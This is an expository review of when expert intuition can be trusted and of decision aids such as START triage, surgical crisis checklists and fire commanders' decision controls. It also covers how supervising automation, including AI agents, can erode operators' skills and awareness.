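Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years looking for where they disagreed, and in 2009 they published an account of when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They accept that skilled intuition is recognition, as in Klein's recognition-primed decision model, and from this they derive two conditions for trusting it.

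1. The work must take place in a high-validity environment, where cues that someone could in principle identify have a stable relationship with what happens next or with the results of possible actions.
2. The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which means prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and clear.

The person doesn't have to be able to name the cues. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without knowing how. A high-validity environment can also still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as high-validity because better choices reliably improve the chances of success, even though a player or a general can choose well and lose.

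Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, and the patients he suspected fell ill because he infected them. He had years of practice and prompt, apparently clear results, and every success would have made him more confident. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach false lessons like this "wicked".

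A job can meet the conditions for expertise in some parts and not in others. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, among others, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking the money owed to a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. This helps explain misplaced confidence, because someone who is often right about one part of the work has no obvious sign that a question falls outside it.

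People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. An answer may come to mind quickly and without visible reasons even when the person lacks the relevant skill, just as a skilled answer does. It can feel especially convincing when several pieces of weak evidence all repeat the same point. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that when people say they are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time.

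The captain in the burning house correctly sensed that something was wrong. Kahneman and Klein would say that he noticed a mismatch in the fire, so his case is not evidence for trusting confidence. Experts can become very good at detecting that a situation does not fit a familiar pattern. Detecting that one's own judgement is faulty is a different skill, and Kahneman and Klein see little sign that even experts have it. An outsider should therefore disregard how sure the expert sounds and ask about the environment and the expert's history of learning in it.

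### Four judgements

A commander who feels that a building is about to collapse probably meets the first condition, since Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building shows early signs of failing. The second is harder to assess. An experienced commander has attended many fires and has imagined and discussed many more, but few of those fires will have ended in collapse, so he has had more practice judging flames than judging whether a floor will hold. The captain did not know that his floor was about to give way. Kahneman and Klein also describe a case in which commanders have had no practice, a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. They conclude that a commander's intuition about a building deserves more trust than a trader's about a share. This seems right, but they offer no figures on how often commanders predict a collapse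 correctly.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a stronger case. The neonatal nurses used real cues, which researchers later confirmed with nurses at a different hospital. The nurses also had the right kind of practice, because they saw many sick infants and learned from test results and the course of the illness whether they had been right. The researchers even turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. But the skill may be narrow. Adults can show the opposite signs, so a nurse with equally long experience on an adult ward might be confidently wrong about a baby.

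A judgement that a share price will rise fails the first condition. If public information showed that a share was too cheap, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Traders get plenty of practice and frequent feedback, but these can't produce skill when there is nothing stable to learn. Kahneman tested this with eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers at one firm. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to come out ahead each year. He correlated the rankings for all 28 pairs of years, and the average correlation was 0.01, which meant the firm had been paying bonuses for luck. Neither the advisers nor their directors disputed the finding or seemed much troubled by it. This was a small sample from a single firm, but Kahneman reports that mutual funds' results also show almost no consistency from year to year. An analyst may still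 be a good judge of whether a company will sell its products, but that is a different question from whether its shares are underpriced.

Long-range political forecasts fail on both counts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some fifteen years studying experts' long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events, and found that highly educated and experienced specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They give the example that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

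Tetlock's result does not fully support their conclusion. Political experts get late, rare and ambiguous feedback on their long-range forecasts, so they might have failed even if useful cues existed. The result also covers only long-range forecasts. An analyst who follows a conflict every day gets much better feedback on short-term judgements, and Kahneman and Klein suggest that success with those may make analysts overconfident about the distant future.

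### What still divided the two authors

Kahneman and Klein called their paper "a failure to disagree" and thought their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman admits he enjoys seeing overconfident pseudo-experts get their comeuppance, while Klein enjoys stories in which bureaucratic procedures fail. Klein still recoils from the word "bias".

Kahneman and Klein both believe that most intuitive judgements are sound, but they have different hunches about how common the exceptions are, and their paper has no data that could settle it. They also worry about different experts. Klein thinks of people who do the same job throughout their careers and occasionally meet an unfamiliar case, which the best of them recognise as unfamiliar. Kahneman thinks of professionals who take knowledge that serves them well for one purpose and apply it to another. Klein's experts seem less prone to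 overconfidence, perhaps because they face personal danger if they are wrong. Engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to give opinions outside their field. How far to trust an expert's confidence in an emergency therefore depends a lot on which kind of expert is on duty, and the same officer could be either kind on different days.

Kahneman and Klein also differ over formal methods. When people resist a formula or decision procedure, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees a reason to doubt the method. They agree that people must supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement, but concede that supervisors become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

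### Later additions to the test

According to Larrick and Feiler's review, researchers agree that expertise exists and that it develops only under certain conditions. The review adds two requirements that make the test for expertise stricter.

Reaching the highest levels of skill usually takes thousands of hours of experience, but people stop improving when the work stops challenging them. A doctor who sees only elementary cases for 10,000 hours will not master difficult ones. To keep improving, people need what the psychologist Anders Ericsson calls deliberate practice, which means working on specific tasks they don't already do well. Twenty years of routine house fires might therefore satisfy a casual reading of Kahneman and Klein's second condition and still leave an officer unprepared for a complicated fire.

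The other demand is for results. Naturalistic researchers often identify experts by reputation, but Larrick and Feiler count people as experts only if they repeatedly perform better than others. They point out that an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently about the stars without ever predicting anything. This demand addresses a weakness in the first condition, which is that people often can't tell in advance whether an environment has high validity. By Kahneman and Klein's own account, the outcome of Tetlock's study was not obvious when he began it. If the only evidence that an environment has valid cues is that its experts seem good, the test is circular. Avoiding this requires a record of correct and incorrect judgements, which is very hard to compile for people who handle rare disasters, though easy for chess players.

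The same review describes an experiment that complicates the sceptics' usual remedy of breaking a judgement into listed parts. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from an accurate written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, probably because it drew their attention to features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not they then saw the photograph. They seem to have had their own way of finding the relevant features and ignoring the rest. A checklist of cues may therefore help a novice and hinder someone already skilled.

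## The case for deciding in advance

The skilled doctors who did worse with a written list already knew what to look for. People who favour deciding in advance are concerned with staff who lack that knowledge, and with experts facing an emergency they may meet once in a career. They argue that an organisation should compare options and study past cases while nobody is in danger, so that in an emergency its staff mostly have to recognise which rule applies and carry out rehearsed actions.

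### Why a simple rule can predict better

A rule that people can follow in seconds has to leave out most of the available information. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that in real-world prediction, using less information can make a judgement more accurate, even when information is free and time is unlimited. Payne and colleagues' simulation could not have shown this, because it counted the most thorough rule as perfectly accurate by definition.

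They discuss two such rules. In tallying, a person counts the cues in favour of each option and gives every cue the same weight. Take-the-best is simpler still. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, they choose that city and ignore everything else. If the cue doesn't separate the cities, they move on to the next most reliable one. Gigerenzer and Brighton measure a cue's reliability, which they call its validity, like this:

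validity = correct inferences using the cue / possible inferences using the cue

A cue that separates 100 pairs of cities and points to the larger one in 80 of them has a validity of 0.8.

Gigerenzer and two colleagues used 20 real data sets to compare both rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the best weight for each cue. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted regression to part of the data and tested all the methods on cases they had held back. Regression matched the known cases best but predicted the new ones worse than either simple rule. Take-the-best predicted the new cases most accurately, although it used an average of 2.4 cues per judgement and the other methods used 7.7.

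The explanation is that weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect accidents of that sample. Statisticians divide a method's expected error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off the predictions would be on average if someone refitted the method to many samples. Variance is how much the predictions would change from one sample to the next, and noise is whatever no method can predict. Regression keeps bias low by adjusting every weight to the data, but with few cases its variance can be large. Tallying has more bias, because equal weights are usually wrong, but its weights are the same for every sample.

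Early research found that tallying did well when the cues were correlated with one another, when even the best equation explained no more than half of the variation in outcomes, and when there were ten or fewer cases per cue. Emergencies often meet these conditions. A fire service trying to predict collapses from eight warning signs, with good records of only 40 fires, would have five cases per sign. A lender with thousands of loan records has much less reason to prefer tallying.

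A short rule still needs well-chosen cues. In the 20 data sets, someone had already chosen and recorded sensible cues. The simple formula in Goldberg's study came close to the best possible equation only because someone had picked the right five scales out of eleven.

Gigerenzer and Klein both defend quick judgement, but they mean different things by intuition. Klein's *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (2015) describes Gigerenzer's heuristics as general-purpose tools that even a novice can use, as long as they suit the statistics of the situation. Klein uses "intuition" to mean a store of patterns a person has built up in one kind of work, much of which they can't put into words.

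He illustrates the difference with a study of burglary. Experienced burglars and police officers both used take-the-best to judge whether a house was worth burgling, while novices weighed and added up the cues. The burglars relied on whether there was an alarm, and the police on whether the ground-floor doors and windows were easy to get through. Klein would want to know how people judge that a house is easy to enter. It might depend on whether bushes hide the burglar, or whether he is tall enough to reach a window left ajar upstairs. An organisation can print "check for an alarm" on a card, but it would struggle to print everything that goes into judging how easy a house is to enter. The simple rule therefore has a clear advantage when the people on duty have never built up the patterns that Klein describes.

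### Sorting the injured by rule

Disaster medicine relies heavily on printed rules. The best known is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, which a fire department and a hospital in California introduced in 1983. Responders use it when there are more injured people than they can treat at once. They give each adult one of four colours: green for minor injuries, yellow for people who can wait, red for those who need treatment immediately, and black for the dead and those they don't expect to survive. Each assessment should take less than a minute. The usual version has four steps:

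1. Ask everyone who can walk to move to a chosen spot. They are green.
2. Check the breathing of each remaining person. If someone isn't breathing, open the airway. They are black if they still don't breathe and red if they start. Anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute is also red.
3. Feel for a pulse at the wrist. Anyone without one is red. (The original version tests instead whether colour returns to a pressed fingernail within two seconds.)
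4. Ask the person to follow a simple command. Those who can't are red, and those who can are yellow.

Suppose a man with a broken leg is lying beside a derailed train. He can't walk, so the responder doesn't tag him green. He is breathing 24 times a minute, so she checks for a pulse and finds one. She asks him to squeeze her hand, and he does, so she tags him yellow and goes to the next person. If he had been breathing 36 times a minute, she would have tagged him red without checking for a pulse. As in take-the-best, she stops at the first sign that determines the tag.

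The broken leg affected the decision only because it stopped him walking. A surgeon who noticed his swollen belly might suspect internal bleeding, but under START she can't take that into account until it affects his breathing, pulse or alertness.

*METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) combined studies in which people used the system. Across 24 studies, responders put 73 per cent of casualties in the correct category, though individual studies ranged from 27 to 99 per cent. They rated about 14 per cent of casualties too urgent, which can swamp hospitals, and about 10 per cent not urgent enough, which can delay life-saving treatment. They had the most trouble with the middle category.

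| Category | Correctly sorted | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Green (minor) | 87 per cent | 70–94 per cent |
| Yellow (can wait) | 66 per cent | 49–87 per cent |
| Red (immediate) | 80 per cent | 40–95 per cent |
| Black (dead or not expected to survive) | 85 per cent | 58–98 per cent |

Franc and colleagues conclude that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster tool. But the 73 per cent mainly measures how well people apply the rule, because most of the casualties were simulated and the studies that explained what counted as correct usually relied on expert opinion. A written rule doesn't guarantee that people will apply it alike. In a German exercise with 25 paramedics, those from the fire brigade put 12 per cent of casualties in the wrong category, while those from other emergency services misclassified 38.5 per cent.

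*A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022) describes an Italian trial that compared people who had learned the START rule with people who hadn't. The researchers recruited 400 non-professional first responders, taught START to a randomly chosen group at the last minute, and asked everyone to sort 30 casualties on paper. Those who had learned the rule sorted 94 per cent correctly, against 60 per cent for the rest. The researchers estimated that the untrained group's mistakes would have caused 458 preventable deaths in 6,000 cases, compared with 91 for the START group. A paper exercise lacks the stress of a real emergency, but the gain is very large for so little training.

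START does less well when researchers judge the rule itself against what happened to real patients. Using data on 208 victims of the July 2005 London bombings, researchers found that START and two other systems would have put only half of the critically injured in the highest category, and three-quarters in the top two. They would hardly ever have put anyone else there. *Management of mass casualty incidents* (2025) describes a much larger study of 195,709 trauma patients. Given two patients aged 16 to 64, one who died and one who survived, START would rank the one who died as more urgent about 80 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These patients were not in mass-casualty incidents, so responders did not have to divide their attention among dozens of people.

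START therefore makes inexperienced people much more useful, but it is a poor substitute for an expert who has time to examine someone. Its users can partly compensate by reassessing patients when more help arrives, since a yellow patient may have become a red one.

### Checklists in an operating-room crisis

Surgical teams have more expertise than a bystander at a train crash, but each member still rarely deals with a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding, even though these happen fairly often in a large hospital. In 2013, Arriaga and colleagues tested whether written checklists would help. Their senior colleague, the surgeon Atul Gawande, told Medical Xpress (2013) that his group had already shown that a routine checklist before surgery can reduce major complications. Checklists are harder to use in a crisis, because the team has to read them while the patient is dying.

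The researchers recruited 17 teams from a teaching hospital and two community hospitals. The teams included anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, with a participant playing the surgeon. They went through 106 simulated crises in a mock operating room. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with a set of crisis checklists and the other half from memory. This design compares each team with itself, so a few exceptionally good teams could not have produced the result.

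The teams missed 23 per cent of the critical steps when working from memory and 6 per cent when using the checklists. After adjustment for differences between hospitals and scenarios, and for learning and tiredness, teams with a checklist were 0.28 times as likely to miss a step (plausible range 0.18 to 0.42). Every team did better with the checklists, according to *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, a summary by AHRQ, the American government agency that funded the trial. Ninety-seven per cent of participants said they would want the team to use a checklist if they were the patient.

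Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* reports that teams with checklists completed all seven steps for treating malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic gases. The steps included stopping the gases, cooling the patient and giving the antidote. An anaesthetist may never have treated a case, so they could easily forget a step. Teams without a checklist took more than a minute and a half to start chest compressions on a patient whose heart had stopped pumping effectively.

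This is much better evidence than the triage studies provide, because the researchers randomised professionals doing their own jobs in realistic conditions. But it covers only crises that had a checklist, and the researchers measured missed steps rather than patients' survival. Since the steps were established treatments, missing fewer of them would very likely help patients.

### A quick check before acting

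Written steps are less help at a fire, where the right action depends on details that no author could list. Fire services can instead decide in advance which questions a commander should ask. Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested three such questions, which they call decision controls, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue Environments* (2015). Once commanders have an action in mind, they ask what they are trying to achieve, what they expect to happen, and whether the benefits are worth the risks.

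These questions are meant to counter the habit, seen in helmet-camera footage, of going straight from assessment to action. Commanders still rely on recognition for their first idea, but they check it before giving the order. The researchers randomly assigned commanders to about an hour of either standard training or training in decision controls. Both groups watched clips of a flood rescue and said what they would do next and why, but only the decision-controls group had to refer to the three questions. Soon afterwards, the commanders took charge of simulated incidents, such as a house fire with a child trapped inside.

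In virtual reality, commanders with standard training showed the same habit. Those who had learned the decision controls stopped to plan more often. They also anticipated what might happen next about 12 times over the three incidents, compared with 5 times in the other group. On a training ground and in a building the researchers had set on fire, commanders who had learned the controls were about equally likely to plan or to act. They anticipated clearly more than the standard group in the burning building, but not on the training ground, where only ten commanders took part.

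The researchers tested whether the check slowed commanders down by measuring how long they took to respond to unexpected events, such as a failed water supply.

| Setting | Commanders | Standard training | Decision controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 5.7 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Training ground | 10 | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Burning building | 24 | 1.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

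None of these differences was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the check slowed anyone down. But in the most realistic setting the commanders who used it took over a second longer on average, and with 24 people the researchers could easily have missed a real delay of that size. An extra second would rarely matter at a house fire, but it could matter to someone with only a few seconds to act.

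More seriously, Cohen-Hatton and Honey did not show that the decisions were any better, as they acknowledge. Some of the extra planning may also have been extra talking, since the training gave commanders practice in stating their goals aloud. Extra talking would still be useful if crews learned the plan from it, but the researchers had no direct evidence of better communication either.

British emergency services adopted the method anyway. According to Cardiff University, where the researchers worked, it is now in national guidance for fire commanders, and since 2016 it has been in the joint guidance that police, fire and ambulance services follow at major incidents. Adopting it was reasonable because it takes little effort and has shown little sign of harm, but its wide adoption is not further evidence that it works.

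### Rehearsal

Rehearsal is meant to let people recall a rule or a question when they are frightened. In stress exposure training, trainees learn how stress is likely to affect them, master the task in calm conditions, and then practise it with gradually more noise, distraction or time pressure. The order matters because people who are overwhelmed from the start may learn little except that they can't cope.

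Payne and colleagues' gambling study gives this idea some indirect support, because the 15-second limit did little harm once the students had practised. That is a reason to practise against the clock, but the study doesn't show whether practising while afraid protects people from fear, because the students had only a few dollars at stake.

Rehearsal also depends on people behaving in the exercise roughly as they would in the emergency. Cohen-Hatton and Honey found that in all three simulated settings, commanders with standard training moved between assessment, planning and action much as other commanders had at real incidents. This is encouraging for fire services, whose commanders now attend fewer real emergencies than they used to. The researchers caution that no simulation reproduces the danger or moral pressure of a real emergency.

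Klein prefers exercises that build patterns. In a tactical decision game, soldiers read a short scenario on paper, an instructor introduces an unexpected problem, and someone must decide almost immediately. Klein's team used these games to teach standard procedures, such as how to cross a dangerous area. If a trainee forgot to post sentinels, the instructor changed the scenario so that the mistake had painful consequences. The soldiers learned only afterwards that the army had a written procedure, and by then they understood the reasons for it. A person who knows why a rule exists is more likely to notice when it doesn't apply.

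Trainees can learn without an instructor by comparing their answers with those of experts. In ShadowBox, a training method, experts first work through a scenario and explain their choices. Trainees then answer the same questions, see a summary of the experts' answers and reasons, and write down how theirs differed. Klein reports that trainees' answers matched the experts' 28 per cent more closely after a few hours.

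That figure comes from the method's developers. Klein helped create the method and co-wrote its evaluation, and ShadowBox Training sells the method. Even if independent researchers confirmed the figure, it would show only that trainees had learned to answer like the experts, who can all overlook the same option. The lieutenant on the overpass overlooked rope, as his profession had, so a panel of his colleagues might have taught trainees to choose the ladder belt too.

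### The premortem

Klein also devised the premortem, a way to look for such blind spots. A team about to adopt a plan imagines that it has carried the plan out and that the result was a disaster. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why the plan failed. They then take turns reading out their reasons and change the plan to deal with the most serious ones.

The technique is a form of mental simulation, but people start from an imagined failure and work back to its causes. This makes it easier for them to speak up. People asked whether a plan has any problems may stay quiet to avoid seeming disloyal, especially if their boss wrote it. When they are asked to explain a failure instead, finding a good reason is a way to be helpful and clever. If a hospital tried this on its crisis checklists, staff might say that nobody could find them, or that each nurse thought another was reading them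 aloud.

A premortem should happen before the event, partly because it takes time and several people, and a commander at a fire can't spare either. Problems are also easier to fix beforehand. The lieutenant didn't discover that a casualty could slip out of the ladder belt until the woman was already in the air. If the crew had imagined a failed rescue with the belt in advance, someone might have thought of this, and they could have bought a smaller belt or practised with rope.

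Doubts raised at that stage can also do harm, because a crew halfway through a rescue may be in more danger if it stops to reconsider than if it finishes. The decision controls suit that moment better, since a commander can go through the three questions without consulting anyone. In a premortem, people can list only the failures they can imagine, and the exercise achieves nothing if the organisation doesn't change the plan in response.

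### When the prepared answer is wrong

Deciding in advance doesn't remove the need to assess the situation, because someone still has to recognise when a rule or checklist applies. A report that people are trapped in a burning building can prompt a commander to send crews in immediately, which is often right. But Cohen-Hatton and Honey point out that the smoke may also show signs of an imminent backdraft, an explosive burst of flame when air reaches a fire that has run short of oxygen, in which case the crews need to do something else first. The rule about trapped people is a good one, but a commander who acts on the report alone has overlooked the smoke. Likewise, a surgical team that misdiagnoses a crisis may correctly follow every step of the wrong checklist.

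Asking what will happen next could catch such a mistake, but only if the commander gives the smoke enough weight to change his answer. The sceptics' warning about confidence applies to rules too. A familiar rule can feel obviously right, and the whole organisation's approval strengthens that feeling.

Sometimes no rule fits. The operators at Three Mile Island kept looking for the right procedure, but nobody had written one for their accident. A larger collection of procedures would have made this less likely, but it would also have taken longer to search and made it easier to assume that the answer was in there. Organisations can prepare better by writing down what should make people abandon a procedure. For example, a fire department might tell commanders to withdraw the crew if water hasn't cooled a room within a minute, even if they can't explain why. The captain in the burning house did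 roughly that, and the rule would give a less experienced officer permission to do the same.

A sound checklist can also take longer than the emergency allows. The crew of US Airways flight 1549 had completed only part of theirs when they landed on the Hudson River. If a checklist's writers overestimate how much time its users will have, the vital step may be on a page that nobody reaches. Putting the most urgent actions first helps, and for some emergencies pilots memorise the opening steps and turn to the written list afterwards. Those steps have to be few and well practised, because struggling to remember them uses up the time that memorising them was meant to save.

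## The case that supervising machines weakens judgement

Drills and checklists work only if the person on duty is following events when the emergency begins, and someone who has spent hours watching a machine do the work may not be. Critics of automation argue that the job itself makes people lose track of events, however careful or well trained they are.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this argument. Writing mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge pointed out that designers who see human operators as unreliable try to replace them with a computer, but leave them the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. The operators also have to watch the computer and take over when it fails. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more it may depend on its operators.

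Bainbridge argues that manual control skills fade when a computer takes over the routine work, so experienced operators who have only been monitoring may handle the controls like beginners. A skilled operator bringing a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, makes very few adjustments, and the process settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot and correct, so it swings around the target. Operators who are out of practice will also find it harder to work out what is wrong, because a swinging gauge could mean either a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction.

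Knowledge of how the plant works fades in a similar way. People most easily remember what they use often, and they learn which actions work by trying them and seeing the results. Many of the people monitoring automated plants in the early 1980s had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on these old skills, which later generations of operators would never acquire.

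Operators who only monitor also lose track of what the plant is doing now. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and partial decisions about what to do next, which are much more useful than a list of readings. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time for this and has to act on very little information.

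Telling operators to pay closer attention won't solve the problem. Even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automatic system may also compensate for a developing fault, which hides the fault until the system can no longer compensate.

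When operators have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong. They need more skill than usual and fewer distractions, but automation has left them with less practice. Correcting their own mistakes also adds to their work.

### Why recognition needs the routine cases

The captain in the burning house sensed trouble because he had fought many ordinary fires and knew how a room should respond to water. If a machine had fought those fires while he watched, he might have seen just as many without having to decide where to aim the water and find out whether he was right. Someone can therefore supervise a machine for twenty years without getting the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein require before they trust an intuition.

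The evidence that skills fade is weaker than the argument implies. The studies of manual control that Bainbridge cites compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, rather than following the same people through years of monitoring. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites reports of lost skills in aviation and driving, along with a review of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. These accidents show that such confusion can kill people, but the review doesn't include the flights that automation saved.

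### Comparing degrees of automation

Experiments can directly compare normal running with failure. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. In a hospital, for example, it might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver a drug through a pump. Onnasch and colleagues counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at any of these four stages or took on a later stage.

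For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. The correlation is +1 if the outcome always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
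| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation usually improved performance while it worked and made performance worse after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. However, the results after a breakdown were mixed. Five of the nine experiments found that more automation did harm, three found practically no effect, and one pointed towards a benefit. The reduction in workload from more automation narrowly missed statistical significance.

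Onnasch and colleagues found a much sharper trade-off in six experiments that compared machines that only informed people with machines that also chose the action. The correlation was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. They suggest that people keep better track of a situation when they choose the actions themselves. This is plausible, but they looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six tested people after a complete breakdown, and the same research group ran both.

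The correlations show how consistently performance changed, but not by how much. The participants in all but four of the experiments were students, who had no long-practised skill to lose, so the decline in performance after a breakdown is better evidence that people lose track of the situation than that they lose expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis's choice of studies was reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the figures to a particular control room, but it does not show that experienced operators avoid the problem.

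### Taking back control of a car

Researchers have measured the return to manual control most thoroughly in cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself under suitable conditions and the driver can read or watch a film, but must take over when alerted. Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control from an automated system.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had received a 60-second countdown, so part of this range reflects how long people chose to take.

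| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reached its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A warning sound, compared with a visual warning only | 1.41 seconds faster |

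The figures for closed eyes and warning sounds each come from five or fewer studies. All these measurements ended when the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, distinguish between the moment a driver's hands return to the wheel and the driver's first conscious input, which other researchers sometimes treat as one. Drivers may put their hands back almost by reflex, and the time they take varies little between situations. The first conscious input comes later, and researchers usually detect it when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Hands on the wheel are therefore poor evidence that the driver has understood what is happening.

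Drivers take even longer to understand what is happening on the road. *Take over!*, a study in which people watched video clips from a driver's viewpoint, reports earlier findings that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness of the situation.

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured how long drivers took to regain steady control after taking over from an automated car. In two simulator experiments, drivers' steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle, and their heart rate and sweating took longer. Drivers in the studies they reviewed had an average of six seconds' warning, so a driver could reach an obstacle before regaining steady control. In the team's earlier work, some drivers braked but could do nothing else to avoid a collision.

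Other researchers found even longer delays. Gruden and colleagues cite three experiments in which drivers took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds to say "stable", meaning that they felt fully in control. In another study, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute out of their lane for over five minutes after taking over. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position on the road. The figures differ partly because each team defined stability differently, but all are several times longer than the average takeover time.

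Some drivers also take far longer than others to respond, and Liang and colleagues point out that a warning timed for the average driver can leave the slower ones in danger. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles. When the cars reached the limits of their steering systems, they alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver relying on that warning would have had almost no chance of reacting in time.

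People sometimes respond faster outside the simulator. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, though those drivers may have been watching for trouble. Driving is also an easier test than many supervisory jobs, because a driver who looks up can see the road, while a plant operator has to work out from instruments what is happening inside the pipes.

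### From autopilots to AI

Endsley summarises three decades of this research as an "automation conundrum". The more work people hand to a machine, and the more reliable it becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is happening and be able to take over.

The improvement can still be worth making. Suppose a system fails ten times a year and its operators can't recover from one failure in five, so there are two accidents a year. An improved version fails once a year, but its operators are out of practice and can't recover from two failures in five. Each failure is now twice as likely to cause an accident, but accidents happen only once every two and a half years on average. The conundrum is a reason not to count on the operators, but it is a reason against the automation only if the rare failures are much more destructive.

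Endsley thinks AI makes the supervisor's job harder still. People often can't see what a learning system bases its decisions on, and if the system keeps learning, their understanding of it goes out of date. People are also bad at noticing what they don't understand. She cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little relationship between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they did. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed the Autopilot system improved their awareness, while 45 per cent said they had become more complacent.

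Her 2023 complaint that AI was "still not that intelligent" quickly became outdated. Her other arguments still apply, because the problems they describe should get worse as AI systems become more capable.

Researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI agents. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) defines these as systems that turn a user's broad goal into a plan and act on it across digital environments, for example by running code or editing documents. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on earlier work on automation to argue that extended use of AI wears down the mental abilities people need to oversee it, and that developers currently make this worse. They want developers to treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the abilities of the agents. Measuring how quickly people lose the abilities needed for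 oversight would require experiments that follow them as they supervise agents.

### Keeping people active

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people who may have to recover from a failure keep at least some of the work of choosing and carrying out actions. An experiment from 1995 had suggested that a medium level of automation combines the benefits of automation and manual control, but their meta-analysis found no level below which more automation was harmless.

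Regular practice at taking over seems to help drivers, but only to a degree. In Merat and colleagues' experiment, drivers controlled the car more steadily when the automation switched off at fixed, predictable times. They still needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their control, and the researchers did not think regularly switching the automation off was a practical way to keep drivers involved.

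Giving people more to do can also backfire. Bainbridge describes a study in which people with a computer aid performed worse because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's. In another study, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was on, presumably because it kept the aircraft steady and left them free to think. Switching everything to manual may therefore be the wrong response to an emergency.

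### Showing the machine's limits

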